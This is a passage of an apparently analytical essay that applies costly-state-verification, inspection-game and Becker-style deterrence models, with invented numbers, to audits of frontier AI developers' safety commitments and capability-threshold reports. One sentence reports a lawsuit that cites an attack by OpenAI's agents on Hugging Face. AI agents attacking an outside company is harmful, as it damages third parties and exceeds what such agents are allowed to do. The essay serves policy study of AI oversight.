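# Costly Verification and Random Audits for AI Developers' Safety Commitments

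## Safety commitments that can be checked only at a cost

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test a model, what protections they will put around it and when they will hold it back. Some are conditional promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous abilities pass a stated threshold until a safeguard is in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy models that reach a "High" capability threshold until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". For models that reach a further threshold, "Critical", the promise also covers development. Outsiders can often find out whether a company is keeping such a promise, but only through an inspection that requires money, staff time and some exposure of secrets. Economists have studied this kind of situation since the 1970s, asking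 mainly how an inspector who does not look every time can still make cheating unprofitable.

Whether the promise binds in a given case depends on the result of a test run by the developer that made it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision. Outsiders then read the conclusion in documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model. It states that the company treats the model as High in biology and that the model does not reach High in AI self-improvement. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

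The Astra announcement is fairly easy to believe because it obliges the company to do expensive things. A statement that a model stays below a threshold is harder to believe, because it frees the developer from an obligation and a dishonest developer would publish the same statement as an honest one.

The obligations are demanding enough to tempt developers to skip them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and says that tighter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release. A developer that quietly skipped such measures would save computing and engineering work and reach the market sooner.

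### Why nobody checks every time

An inspection, meaning any costly outside check of a commitment, could settle most of these doubts. The inspector might be a regulator, a hired auditor or a third party acting for rival developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the cost of audits at four levels of assurance, with what they call "very high uncertainty". At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system, mostly from outside, for about $300,000 to $600,000. The next level takes months, adds internal documents and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues think the third level is very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. They advocate auditing, so they have little reason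 to exaggerate its cost.

For a company that trains frontier models, these fees are modest. The other burdens may matter more. Few auditors understand both AI evaluation and corporate security, and Brundage and colleagues list increasing their number among the most urgent problems. Auditors also need their own computing power to run and repeat tests, and Brundage and colleagues warn that using more of it may cancel out any savings from automation. The developer's staff have to give interviews, find records and explain their tools. If a release has to wait for the result, a few weeks of delay may well cost the developer more than the audit.

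A deep inspection can also expose secrets, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, internal tools and security documents. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, and that an auditor who works for several developers could carry information from one to another. They suggest remedies from other industries, such as secure rooms on the developer's premises and audit teams that each see only part of the material. One technical scheme, in which each side keeps its own material hidden during an evaluation, has so far run only on small systems not in commercial use.

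In November 2026, OpenAI published years of its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Laboratories usually guard such data closely, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Yet the scores come from tests on the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites the technology site TechCrunch. Pachocki wanted developers to commit to limits based partly on perplexity. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters,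 his proposal does not specify who would verify that a developer had met the conditions for going further.

Eight days later, OpenAI returned to the theme in *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complains there that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. Rivals are therefore among the people who most want to see the result of an inspection, but they are also the people a developer most wants to keep from seeing the details.

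Audit results can go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. Anyone who relies on inspections therefore has to keep paying for new ones. This is the practical argument for checking only some reports and relying on the possibility of a check to deter false claims in the rest.

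### A hidden fact and a hidden action

Two things may be hidden from the inspector. The first is a fact, the result of the capability test. By assumption in the models, the developer does not choose this result. It learns the result privately and then reports it, truthfully or not. The second is an action, whether the developer runs the safeguard. The developer may skip it and say that it is running.

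The theory of costly state verification, which the economist Robert Townsend introduced in 1979, covers cases where one party privately knows a fact and reports it, and the other can learn the truth only by paying for a check. Inspection games apply when the hidden thing is an action. The developer and inspector each choose without seeing the other's choice, and the inspector has made no binding promise about when to look. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) offers a small example from AI, in which a company must make a trained model "forget" certain data, even though this may worsen the model's performance. The company decides how thoroughly to do it and an auditor decides how intensively to check, each without knowing what the other has done.

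The distinction between a hidden fact and a hidden action matters because an inspector can treat developers differently depending on what they report about a fact. A developer that reports a model above the threshold admits that it has expensive obligations, while one that reports it below claims an exemption. With a hidden action, the reports may not differ, since compliant and cheating developers alike will say that the safeguard is on. The fact can also be checked by rerunning the test on a stored copy of the model, whereas checking the action requires the developer's own records of what was running on a particular day.

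A dispute from February 2026 involved both an alleged action and a factual claim about a model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with High cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that its tests had not found that ability. The law at issue, California's SB 53, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they do.

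The case also shows where the tidy models strain. They assume that the developer knows the fact exactly, whereas OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. And part of the quarrel was about wording. OpenAI called its own text ambiguous; Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. No inspection of the model can settle what a sentence in the framework meant. (The framework can also shift. Under the 2025 update, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and still keeps its own safeguards more protective.)

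In February, California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way. In November the state sued OpenAI, making the as yet unproven allegation that it had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, one basis of the suit is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

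### What it takes to deter a breach

The basic condition involves five quantities. The right-hand column of the table gives their values for an invented developer that serves as a running example.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | inspection probability | chance that a given report or period is inspected | to be chosen |
| d | detection rate | chance that an inspection finds a breach that is there | 1, unless stated |
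| G | gain from breach | what the developer gains by breaking the commitment | $200 million |
| F | penalty | what a detected breach costs the developer, in money or its equivalent | $1 billion |
| k | inspection cost | what one inspection costs, including the burden on the developer where stated | $2 million |

Suppose the developer cares only about expected money. If it keeps the commitment, it gains nothing and pays nothing. If it breaks the commitment, it gains G. With probability p an inspection follows, with probability d that inspection finds the breach, and then the developer pays F. On average a breach therefore brings G − p × d × F. The developer has no reason to cheat when this amount is zero or less, which is the deterrence condition:

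p × d × F ≥ G

The expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain G. This calculation assumes that the developer keeps G even when caught. If the inspector can also take the gain away, for instance by forcing the developer to withdraw the model, that loss counts as part of F.

The chance of detection is p times d, which can be small even when both are moderate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection. An auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls, so each control has a 0.4 chance of being examined, and the auditor notices a defect in an examined control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given defect in one audit is then 0.32. Over three annual audits, it rises to about 0.69, provided that the defect persists and the audits are independent.

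The inspection cost k does not appear in the condition because what the inspector pays does not affect a developer's decision to cheat. A high k may, however, tempt the inspector to skip inspections it has announced. The threshold in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a model of people who game an automated decision system, has the same form, comparing the audit probability times the penalty with the gain. This form relies on the assumption that the auditor has committed itself to the audit policy and that the audited parties can observe it. If either part fails, deterrence depends on the audit probability that the audited parties expect, so a developer that expects no inspection is not deterred even if one is planned.

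### How realistic the invented figures are

Suppose that 90% of the invented developer's models actually fall below the capability threshold and 10% do not. An inspector who checked ten typical models would spend $20 million, including $18 million to confirm that nine of them were below the threshold. With d = 1, the deterrence condition holds once p reaches 0.2, since a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $200 million.

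The values are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and some of them favor the inspector. A k of $2 million is consistent with the estimates for the second level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but d = 1 is too high for an audit at that price. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at this level cannot detect sophisticated fraud or undisclosed training runs, and that the auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. An F of $1 billion is also generous. Nolan describes the fines available under SB 53 as potentially running into millions of dollars, so most of the penalty would have to come from elsewhere, such as lost customers or a forced withdrawal. There is little evidence for estimating G. OpenAI has published the monitoring burden as a share of computing but has not put a dollar figure on the delays.

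If k covers only the auditor's bill, an inspector with these figures might as well check every model, since $2 million is small beside $200 million. The case for checking every model is weaker if k also includes a delayed release and the risk of leaked secrets, or if there are too few competent inspectors to check them all.

### How often, on what trigger, with what penalty

The theory helps the inspector, or the law behind it, decide how often to inspect, what should trigger an inspection, and how large the penalty for a detected breach should be. A trigger is a report, event or signal that makes an inspection certain or more likely, which could be a serious incident or a report that a model falls just below the threshold. These choices depend on one another. A larger penalty allows fewer inspections for the same deterrence, and a good trigger directs inspections to the cases where a breach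 is more likely. All of this assumes that the inspections happen. They do if the inspector has a binding inspection rule, meaning a policy fixed in advance that it cannot drop when inspecting no longer seems worth the cost, but real inspectors may not have one.

Practical proposals tend to address these choices separately. Brundage and colleagues, for example, recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for what changes daily. They base the schedule mainly on how quickly each thing changes, without calculating what a developer would gain by cheating between reviews.

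No published model appears to solve the whole problem for frontier developers. *Governing AI Forgetting* covers only the duty to remove data from a trained model. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the inspection game to a "solver" that does a task and an auditor that checks its output, which is quite different from a company reporting on its own thresholds. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) finds that the earlier formal models it surveys treat an audit as essentially a single encounter, and that recent work on what AI auditors need has assumed that the company follows the rules of the audit. A frontier developer meets its inspectors repeatedly, its test results and conduct are both private, and it may have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

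We therefore have to derive conclusions about such a developer from models that economists built for borrowers, taxpayers and others. The algebra applies equally well to the developer's circumstances, but whether a real AI company weighs p, d, F and G as the models require is an empirical question that we cannot answer with invented figures.

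## Which reports should lead to an inspection

The oldest of these models, in Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), explains why closely held companies issue bonds that pay a fixed sum unless the company goes bankrupt. A company that borrows for a risky project could instead share the risk with the lender by letting the repayment rise and fall with the project's profits. Townsend attributes the fixed payment to the cost of finding out what a project has earned. His explanation depends on which of the borrower's reports are worth checking, and much of it also applies to an AI developer's reports.

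In Townsend's model, a borrower and a lender sign a contract before either knows how much the borrower will earn. Later, only the borrower sees its income. The lender can learn it only through verification, which costs money and is always accurate. The contract specifies which incomes lead to verification and what the borrower pays in each case. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, applied the idea to borrowing for an investment and showed that the best contract is standard debt. Their version is easier to follow because both sides care only about expected money. Attar and Campioni, in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*, break its proof into steps.

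### Why the lender checks only claims of inability to pay

All reports that the lender leaves unverified must carry the same repayment, D. If one such report required the borrower to pay $50 million and another $70 million, a borrower who owed $70 million would file the $50 million report, and nobody would find out.

A borrower whose report is verified cannot pay more than D in total, including the cost of the verification. Otherwise, any borrower who has D would report an income that the lender does not verify, and pay D.

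A borrower that has earned less than D cannot pay the D it would owe without a verification, so the lender must verify every income below D. The lender gains nothing by verifying higher incomes, because it can collect D from those borrowers without a verification and could collect no more after one.

When the lender verifies a borrower's income, the cheapest arrangement is for the lender to take everything left after the verification cost. If the lender let the borrower keep some of it, the lender would need a higher D from everyone else to earn the same average return. More incomes would then fall below the line and need verification.

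The result is an ordinary debt contract. The borrower owes D, defaults by reporting earnings below D, and is then verified through bankruptcy proceedings. This contract requires the fewest verifications of any that give the lender the same average return.

An invented example shows the saving. The borrower is equally likely to earn $30, $60, $90 or $120 million. Each verification costs $6 million, paid from the borrower's money, and the lender must receive $45 million on average. The table compares a $52 million debt with a contract that gives the lender 60% of income.

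| Borrower's income ($ million) | Lender receives under debt | Verification? | Lender receives under 60% share | Verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | yes | 18 | yes |
| 60 | 52 | no | 36 | yes |
| 90 | 52 | no | 54 | yes |
| 120 | 52 | no | 72 | no |
| Average | 45 | 1 in 4 | 45 | 3 in 4 |

Under the sharing contract, only the report of $120 million needs no check, since nobody gains by claiming the highest income. Verification costs $4.5 million on average under sharing and $1.5 million under debt, and the borrower keeps the difference. Townsend contrasts bonds and shares in the same way, because outside shareholders have to verify the profits a company claims.

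The borrower in Townsend's model dislikes risk, which changes the last step of the proof. Attar and Campioni explain that the lender then leaves a borrower in default with a fixed amount, as a kind of insurance. The lender still verifies only low incomes. Townsend proved this for a verification cost that grows with the relief the borrower receives and, under further assumptions, for a fixed cost. Both proofs assume that the lender either always or never verifies a given report, although Townsend also found that verifying at random can be cheaper.

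### Safeguards in place of repayment

When the argument is applied to an AI developer, the private fact is the result of a capability test, and the developer owes safeguards instead of money. This application is an inference from the economists' work, which was about loans and insurance.

If a rule-setter accepts two different reports without inspection and one of them brings lighter safeguards, a developer that cares only about money will file that one, whatever its test showed. All uninspected reports must therefore lead to the same safeguards. These have to be the full safeguards, because otherwise developers of dangerous models could use light ones. Under the resulting rule, "full safeguards unless inspected", every developer applies full safeguards by default. The rule-setter inspects any developer that claims its model needs less, and allows lighter safeguards if the claim proves true.

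The rule-setter should then check the reassuring reports. An admission of danger, like OpenAI's about Astra, brings its own obligations, so the rule-setter has no more reason to check it than a lender has to inspect the books of a borrower that pays in full. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule-setter would need to check OpenAI's statement that the model does not reach High in AI self-improvement, but would not need to check the capability behind its statement that the model counts as High in biology.

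The same holds within a framework that has several levels. If Critical brings heavier duties than High, "High but not Critical" is also a request for relief. A rule-setter who accepted both reports without inspection, each with its own safeguards, would be giving the developer a choice like the one between the $50 million and $70 million repayments in the first step of the proof.

In the running example, 90% of the models fall below the threshold. Inspecting every "below threshold" report costs 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million per model on average, only a tenth less than the $2 million it would cost to inspect every model. A lender saves much more by inspecting only the borrowers who ask for relief, because most borrowers pay what they owe. Nearly all AI developers ask for relief, at least with these invented figures, which is a good reason to look for something cheaper than inspecting every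 "below threshold" report.

The rule-setter could also require full safeguards on every model and never inspect. The lender has no equivalent option, because a borrower with $30 million cannot pay $52 million, whereas a developer can run expensive safeguards on a harmless model, even though this is wasteful. If the safeguards cost the developer about as much as it would gain by skipping them, $200 million, this policy wastes 0.9 × $200 million = $180 million per model on average. Spending $1.8 million on inspections to avoid that waste is clearly worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if delays and leaked secrets raised the cost of an inspection to $50 million, but not at $200 million. One of Townsend's examples has a similar pattern. The lender verifies every income when verification is free, and the range of incomes it verifies shrinks to nothing as the cost approaches the whole value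 of the relief.

The timing of the inspection also matters. In the loan model, a borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming a low income, because the lender checks the claim before setting the payment. If an AI model is likewise inspected before the developer may release it with lighter safeguards, a developer caught in a false report has to install the full ones. It never receives the $200 million, so even a small fine would deter it, provided that the inspection always takes place and never errs. This is a considerable advantage over inspecting after release where the law allows only modest fines, but honest developers have to wait for the inspection before they can release their models with lighter safeguards.

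### What the loan model takes for granted

A lender can see whether the money has arrived, but safeguards are much harder to observe, which is probably the weakest point of the translation from lending to AI. A developer whose model is above the threshold could report this truthfully, avoid the inspection of its test results, and then leave the safeguards off. "Full safeguards unless inspected" therefore works only if someone also checks that the safeguards are running. Outsiders can do some of this checking, for example by sending dangerous requests to a public model and seeing whether it refuses, but they cannot test the security of a company's internal systems in the same way.

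The proof also assumes that verification reveals the truth. Suppose instead that an inspection finds a false "below threshold" report with probability d. A developer that lies then keeps its gain G with probability 1 − d. With probability d it has to install the safeguards after all and also pays a fine, which we can call f. Lying does not pay if

d × f ≥ (1 − d) × G

This is the earlier deterrence condition with p = 1 and with the lost gain counted in the penalty, so that F = f + G. For G = $200 million, the fine must be at least $50 million if the detection rate is 0.8, $200 million if it is 0.5, and $800 million if it is 0.2. Inspecting every reassuring report removes the need for fines only when the inspections are very good. Audits at the price assumed in the running example cannot detect sophisticated fraud, so they may have a low detection rate against the developers that matter most.

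Where a developer does not know its own result, as with OpenAI and long-range autonomy, an honest report can be wrong. The rule copes quite well when a developer wrongly believes its model is dangerous, because the unneeded safeguards waste the developer's money but harm nobody else. A developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless will be inspected, but the inspection helps only if it uses a better test. Rerunning the developer's own test can expose a lie about the score, but if the test is too weak to find the dangerous ability, the second run will miss it too.

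The rule-setter must also know which reports reduce a developer's obligations, and this can be hard to tell from the text of a framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI based its defense on its finding about long-range autonomy, so an inspector who checked only claims to be below the cybersecurity threshold would have missed that finding. Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release, so a statement about the rival's safeguards can also reduce OpenAI's obligations. A sensible way to list the triggers for inspection would be to start with the obligations and identify every statement that can remove one.

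Some developers may also overstate what their models can do, perhaps to impress investors. Under this rule, developers that do so must adopt a full set of safeguards, so there is little reason to inspect their reports.

### Developers that avoid the test

A developer can also remain ignorant on purpose. If obligations begin only when a test shows a dangerous ability, the easiest way to avoid them is not to test. The developer can then truthfully say that it has found nothing.

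Suppose the invented developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold. If safeguards are required only after a positive result, running the test has an expected safeguard cost of 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million, and skipping it costs nothing. If full safeguards are the default, skipping the test costs $200 million. Running it has an expected cost of $20 million, or $21.8 million if the developer also pays for the inspection of a favorable result. These figures leave out the cost of the test itself, which is small by comparison. Under the default, skipping the test costs as much as reporting a positive result, so a developer that expects a favorable result has a strong reason to run the test.

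A developer may still choose a weak test. If it puts little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, it will probably find few of them and can truthfully report a low score. The inspector therefore has to judge whether the test was demanding enough, and refuse relief if it was not. Few auditors have the expertise to do this. The rule-setter also has to say beforehand what counts as a sufficient test, which is difficult where the field has not agreed on one.

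### When the regulator can set standards but not collect money

The lender in the debt contract takes whatever the borrower has left. A safety regulator may be unable to collect or pay out money, and may only be able to vary the standards it sets. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) works out what such a regulator should do, using pollution limits as the example.

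Each firm in this model privately knows the strictest standard under which it would still operate. That standard is strict for a clean firm and lax for a dirty one. Every firm would like a laxer standard than it needs, while the regulator wants to give each firm the strictest one it would accept. The regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals what that standard is, but it cannot impose fines. A firm can also refuse the standard it receives and leave, in which case both sides get nothing, so the worst punishment for lying is a standard that the firm will refuse.

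In the main benchmark, the regulator has full commitment, meaning that it can bind itself in advance to both its inspection probabilities and the standards that follow. The best policy then divides firms into up to three groups. The cleanest firms receive the same standard and are not inspected. Firms in the middle are inspected with a probability strictly between zero and one. The regulator offers the dirtiest firms no standard they could accept, so they drop out.

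Firms that are not inspected face a common standard because, if two of them could obtain different standards, both would ask for the laxer one. The first step of the debt proof uses the same reasoning.

More surprisingly, a truthful firm in the middle group gets a laxer standard if it is inspected than if it is not, and both standards are laxer than it needs. A firm that lied can get the standard for uninspected firms if it escapes inspection, but it can never get the laxer standard that truthful firms receive after an inspection. The regulator can therefore make that laxer standard generous without attracting liars, and tighten the standard for firms it does not inspect. This makes lying less attractive, so the regulator no longer has to inspect every time. Ahmadzadeh shows that inspecting a whole range of firms with certainty is never best, because the regulator could always inspect slightly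 less often, save some of the cost and adjust the standards to keep firms honest.

The dirtiest firms drop out because keeping them in the scheme would require too many inspections or let cleaner firms claim too many concessions by imitating them.

If the regulator may not randomize, the best policy looks much more like debt. Clean firms still share a standard without inspection. The regulator inspects every firm in the middle group and then gives it exactly the standard it needs, provided that the regulator values the firm's operation at no less than the cost of the inspection. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, reach a related result for someone who delegates a decision to a better-informed agent biased toward higher actions. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit with an escape clause.

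The private fact in Ahmadzadeh's model is closer to a developer's claim that it cannot afford a given safeguard than to a claim, based on a capability result, that its model is harmless. Both claims are requests for relief, though, and the inspections go to the developers who make them. The model also suggests that the default need not be the most demanding standard. A common standard that most developers can meet without asking for relief saves inspections, but it is laxer than some of them need. It may be too lax for a dangerous capability, in which case the argument for full safeguards as the default stands.

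The reward for truthful firms would be awkward in AI safety. After establishing what safeguards a developer can bear, the regulator would knowingly accept weaker ones because the developer was honest. Ahmadzadeh regards full commitment as a useful benchmark but an unrealistic assumption for this reason, and under weaker commitment the regulator's best policies involve no random inspection. A faster review of the developer's next AI model might be a safer reward, but the economic model does not cover it.

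Ahmadzadeh's model, like the debt model, relies on inspections that never err. For contrast, Ahmadzadeh cites a 1989 model by Banks, in which an agency requests a budget and inspections sometimes fail to reveal the truth. In Banks's model, every agency makes the same request whatever it privately knows, so the requests carry no information. Faulty inspections are not the only cause, because the overseer also cannot commit to anything in advance. Still, the result suggests that using reports to trigger inspections can fail completely, since an inspector cannot use identical reports to decide whom to inspect.

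Excluding an AI developer can also do harm that the economic model leaves out. Ahmadzadeh notes that a firm's refusal can mean shutting down, staying out of the market or moving to another jurisdiction, and gives the regulator a payoff of zero in each case. But a developer that moves abroad may train the same AI system there, with effects that reach the country it left. If its departure gives the regulator a negative payoff, the regulator should exclude fewer developers than the economic model recommends and spend more on inspecting those that say they cannot meet the standard.

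## How often to inspect and how large the penalty must be

In the running example, a rule-setter that inspects every "below threshold" report pays $1.8 million per model on average and deters lying by a wide margin. It can inspect only a random selection of these reports and still deter lying, because a developer must decide whether to lie before it learns whether it will be inspected.

Random selection also loosens a restriction of the debt contract, which requires the same repayment for all unverified reports. If developers risk inspection when they request lighter safeguards but not when they admit danger, the rule-setter can require different safeguards in the two cases, even while leaving most requests unchecked.

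### The lowest inspection probability that deters

Dividing both sides of the deterrence condition by d × F gives the minimum inspection probability:

p = G / (d × F)

If an inspection finds every breach (d = 1), the minimum inspection rate is the 20% found earlier. The rule-setter then inspects one in five of the "below threshold" reports, and the average cost per model falls from $1.8 million to $0.36 million. If an inspection finds only half of the breaches (d = 0.5), the minimum rate doubles to 40%.

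Now suppose that the rule-setter also takes the gain back when it catches a developer, and let F stand for the fine alone. A developer that lies now keeps G only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − p × d. Otherwise it pays F. Lying breaks even when (1 − p × d) × G = p × d × F, which gives

p = G / (d × (F + G))

The minimum is then 16.7% with d = 1 and 33.3% with d = 0.5. The same formula applies to inspections before release.

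If the developer keeps its gain and F is below G / d, even inspecting every report will not deter it. The rule-setter then needs better inspections or a larger penalty. In the running example, G / d is $200 million when d is 1, $400 million when d is 0.5 and $1 billion when d is 0.2.

The table shows how the fine and the inspection probability trade off when the developer also loses its gain.

| Fine | Minimum p if d = 1 | Average inspection cost per model if d = 1 | Minimum p if d = 0.5 |
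|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | $1.8 million | cannot deter |
| $50 million | 80% | $1.44 million | cannot deter |
| $200 million | 50% | $0.9 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | 16.7% | $0.3 million | 33.3% |
| $10 billion | 2.0% | $0.035 million | 3.9% |

Most of the saving comes from the first billion dollars of fine. After that, there is little inspection cost left to save.

### Why the minimum is too low in practice

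A developer that faces exactly the minimum inspection probability is indifferent between honesty and lying, so the rule-setter cannot count on it to be honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that this indifference can matter a great deal. In its model, an overseer announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and a large population of claimants then settles on whichever stable pattern of behavior is worst for the overseer.

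In their example, half of the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Someone who falsely claims 2 gains 1 and pays 4 if audited, so the minimum audit probability is 1/4. Just above 1/4, everyone tells the truth and the overseer's payoff is close to 15/8. At exactly 1/4, all the claimants entitled to 1 may lie, which would cut the payoff to 1/4. The overseer has no exactly optimal policy because it can always do better by moving an audit probability above 1/4 closer to 1/4.

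A more practical reason for an AI rule-setter to leave a margin is that it does not know G. Inspecting 25% of the reports instead of 20% costs an extra $90,000 per model and deters violations that would gain a developer up to $250 million. If developers differ in what they would gain and the rule-setter cannot tell them apart, it has to set the inspection probability high enough to deter the one with the most to gain.

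A fixed budget creates a different problem, because each additional false claim lowers the chance that any one request is inspected. Imagine 100 models in a year, 90 of them truly below the threshold, and enough inspectors for 19 visits. If everyone is honest, the inspectors check 19 of 90 requests for lighter safeguards, or 21%, and no developer would gain by lying. If the developers of the other ten models lie to get lighter safeguards, the same 19 visits cover 100 requests, the probability falls to 19%, and all ten gain by lying. Either outcome can persist. Das and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which implies that the inspectors in this example need more than 20 visits to rule out the outcome where all ten lie. The proof assumes so many claimants that no single one affects the audit rate, which only roughly describes an industry with a handful of frontier developers.

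Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, an overseer that pays for each audit gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before it sets the audit rates, compared with announcing the rates in advance. One assumption is that penalties do not rise faster, in proportion, than the payments people claim. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work, which is a serious gap for AI, where d may be well below 1.

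In some of their simulations, the best policy tolerates false claims because stopping them would take too many audits. That may be reasonable for a benefits agency, but it is much harder to accept when a false claim means that a dangerous model runs without its safeguards.

### Rewarding developers that told the truth

So far, an honest developer gets only one thing from an inspection, the lighter safeguards it asked for. In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) modeled anyone who wants money from people whose wealth is hidden, such as a tax collector. They found that an inspector can do better by paying people who pass.

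The collector chooses how much a person pays after each possible report of their wealth, how likely an audit is, and what the person pays instead if audited. Audits are always accurate, and nobody can pay more than they own. Border and Sobel show that in any scheme without wasted audits, people who report more wealth pay more and are less likely to be audited, and those who make the highest report are never audited. People whom an audit finds truthful never pay more than they would have without it, and they often get money back.

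One of their examples has three levels of wealth and an audit cost of 1. The best scheme looks like this:

| Wealth | Share of people | Payment without an audit | Audit probability | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.2 | 0 | no audit |

A person with wealth 3 gains nothing on average by lying. Telling the truth leaves them with 0.8. Claiming to have 2 leaves them with 1 if they are not audited, which has probability 4/5, and with nothing if they are. Claiming to have 1 leaves them with 2 with probability 2/5 and with nothing otherwise. Both lies therefore also average 0.8. The collector raises 1.1 per person after paying for the audits. Without random audits it could raise at most 1.0, for instance by charging everyone 1 and auditing nobody.

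The collector can charge people more when they aren't audited and refund the extra money after a clean audit. Honest people pay no more on average, and the collector can audit less often. The refund works like the laxer standard for truthful firms in Ahmadzadeh's model, since a liar can never receive it.

Border and Sobel also show that if the collector cannot resist taking everything from everyone it audits, random audits bring in no more than the best scheme without them. For AI developers, this implies at least that a developer that passes an inspection must actually receive the lighter safeguards it asked for.

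A stronger version helps when the penalty is limited. Suppose a developer gains $200 million by lying, keeps that gain even when caught, and can pay at most $500 million. With a plain fine of $500 million, deterring the lie requires inspecting 40% of its reports. Suppose instead that every request for lighter safeguards carries a $100 million charge, and each developer that passes an inspection gets that sum back plus $300 million. If the inspection probability is 25%, an honest developer loses $100 million three times in four and gains $300 million once in four, so it breaks even. A liar gains $200 million but pays $100 million if it isn't inspected and $500 million in total if it is. It also breaks even, so the minimum inspection probability falls from 40% to 25%.

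According to Ahmadzadeh, Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed that random verification can also be best when people dislike risk. Border and Sobel add that honest people in this case still prefer an audit to no audit, but that taking everything from one honest person and nothing from another is generally no longer efficient, because the uncertainty is itself a burden.

Governments are unlikely to pay an AI company $300 million for having told the truth, and because inspections are imperfect, some of these rewards would go to liars. A smaller reward is easier to defend. Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that the justice system should in principle repay the defense costs of people it charges and then acquits. By the same reasoning, an inspector could compensate honest developers for staff time and delay. This would hardly change the incentive to lie, but it would remove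 a reason for honest companies to resist inspections.

### Very large penalties and very rare inspections

Das and colleagues prove that an overseer that increases its penalties can cut its audit probabilities in the same proportion without changing anyone's behavior. Taken to the limit, this result implies that the overseer should set enormous penalties and hardly ever inspect. Economists usually trace the idea to Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974).

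Becker assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He then asks what level of enforcement minimizes the total loss to society, which includes the harm from offenses and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, a set of course notes from Amherst College, puts the social cost of a fine at about zero because the money only changes hands. Catching more offenders requires police and courts, whereas a larger fine seems to cost nothing extra, so it looks efficient to raise the fine and spend less on police.

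In the running example, a $10 billion penalty allows p to fall to 2% and the average inspection cost to fall to $36,000 per model. With a $100 billion penalty, they fall to 0.2% and $3,600. Stigler accepts this logic but looks for reasons not to keep raising the penalty and inspecting less. Becker had limited the punishment by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, but Stigler finds this unconvincing for crimes such as murder and arson.

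For AI developers, raising the penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion saves only $324,000 per model, which is small compared with the $200 million at stake, so even fairly weak objections count against the increase.

The most obvious objection to relying on heavy fines is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Border and Sobel cap penalties at a person's wealth, which rules out Becker's solution in their model. If an AI developer would gain $200 million from a violation and has assets of $500 million, a $10 billion fine is really a $500 million fine, and the minimum inspection probability is 40%. If it has $150 million and keeps its gain, no fine will deter it. The rule-setter can inspect poorer developers more often and also take back the gain, which would deter the $150 million company at an inspection probability of 57%. The largest developers can pay much more, so this objection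 does not rule out heavy fines for them.

#### When inspectors accuse honest developers

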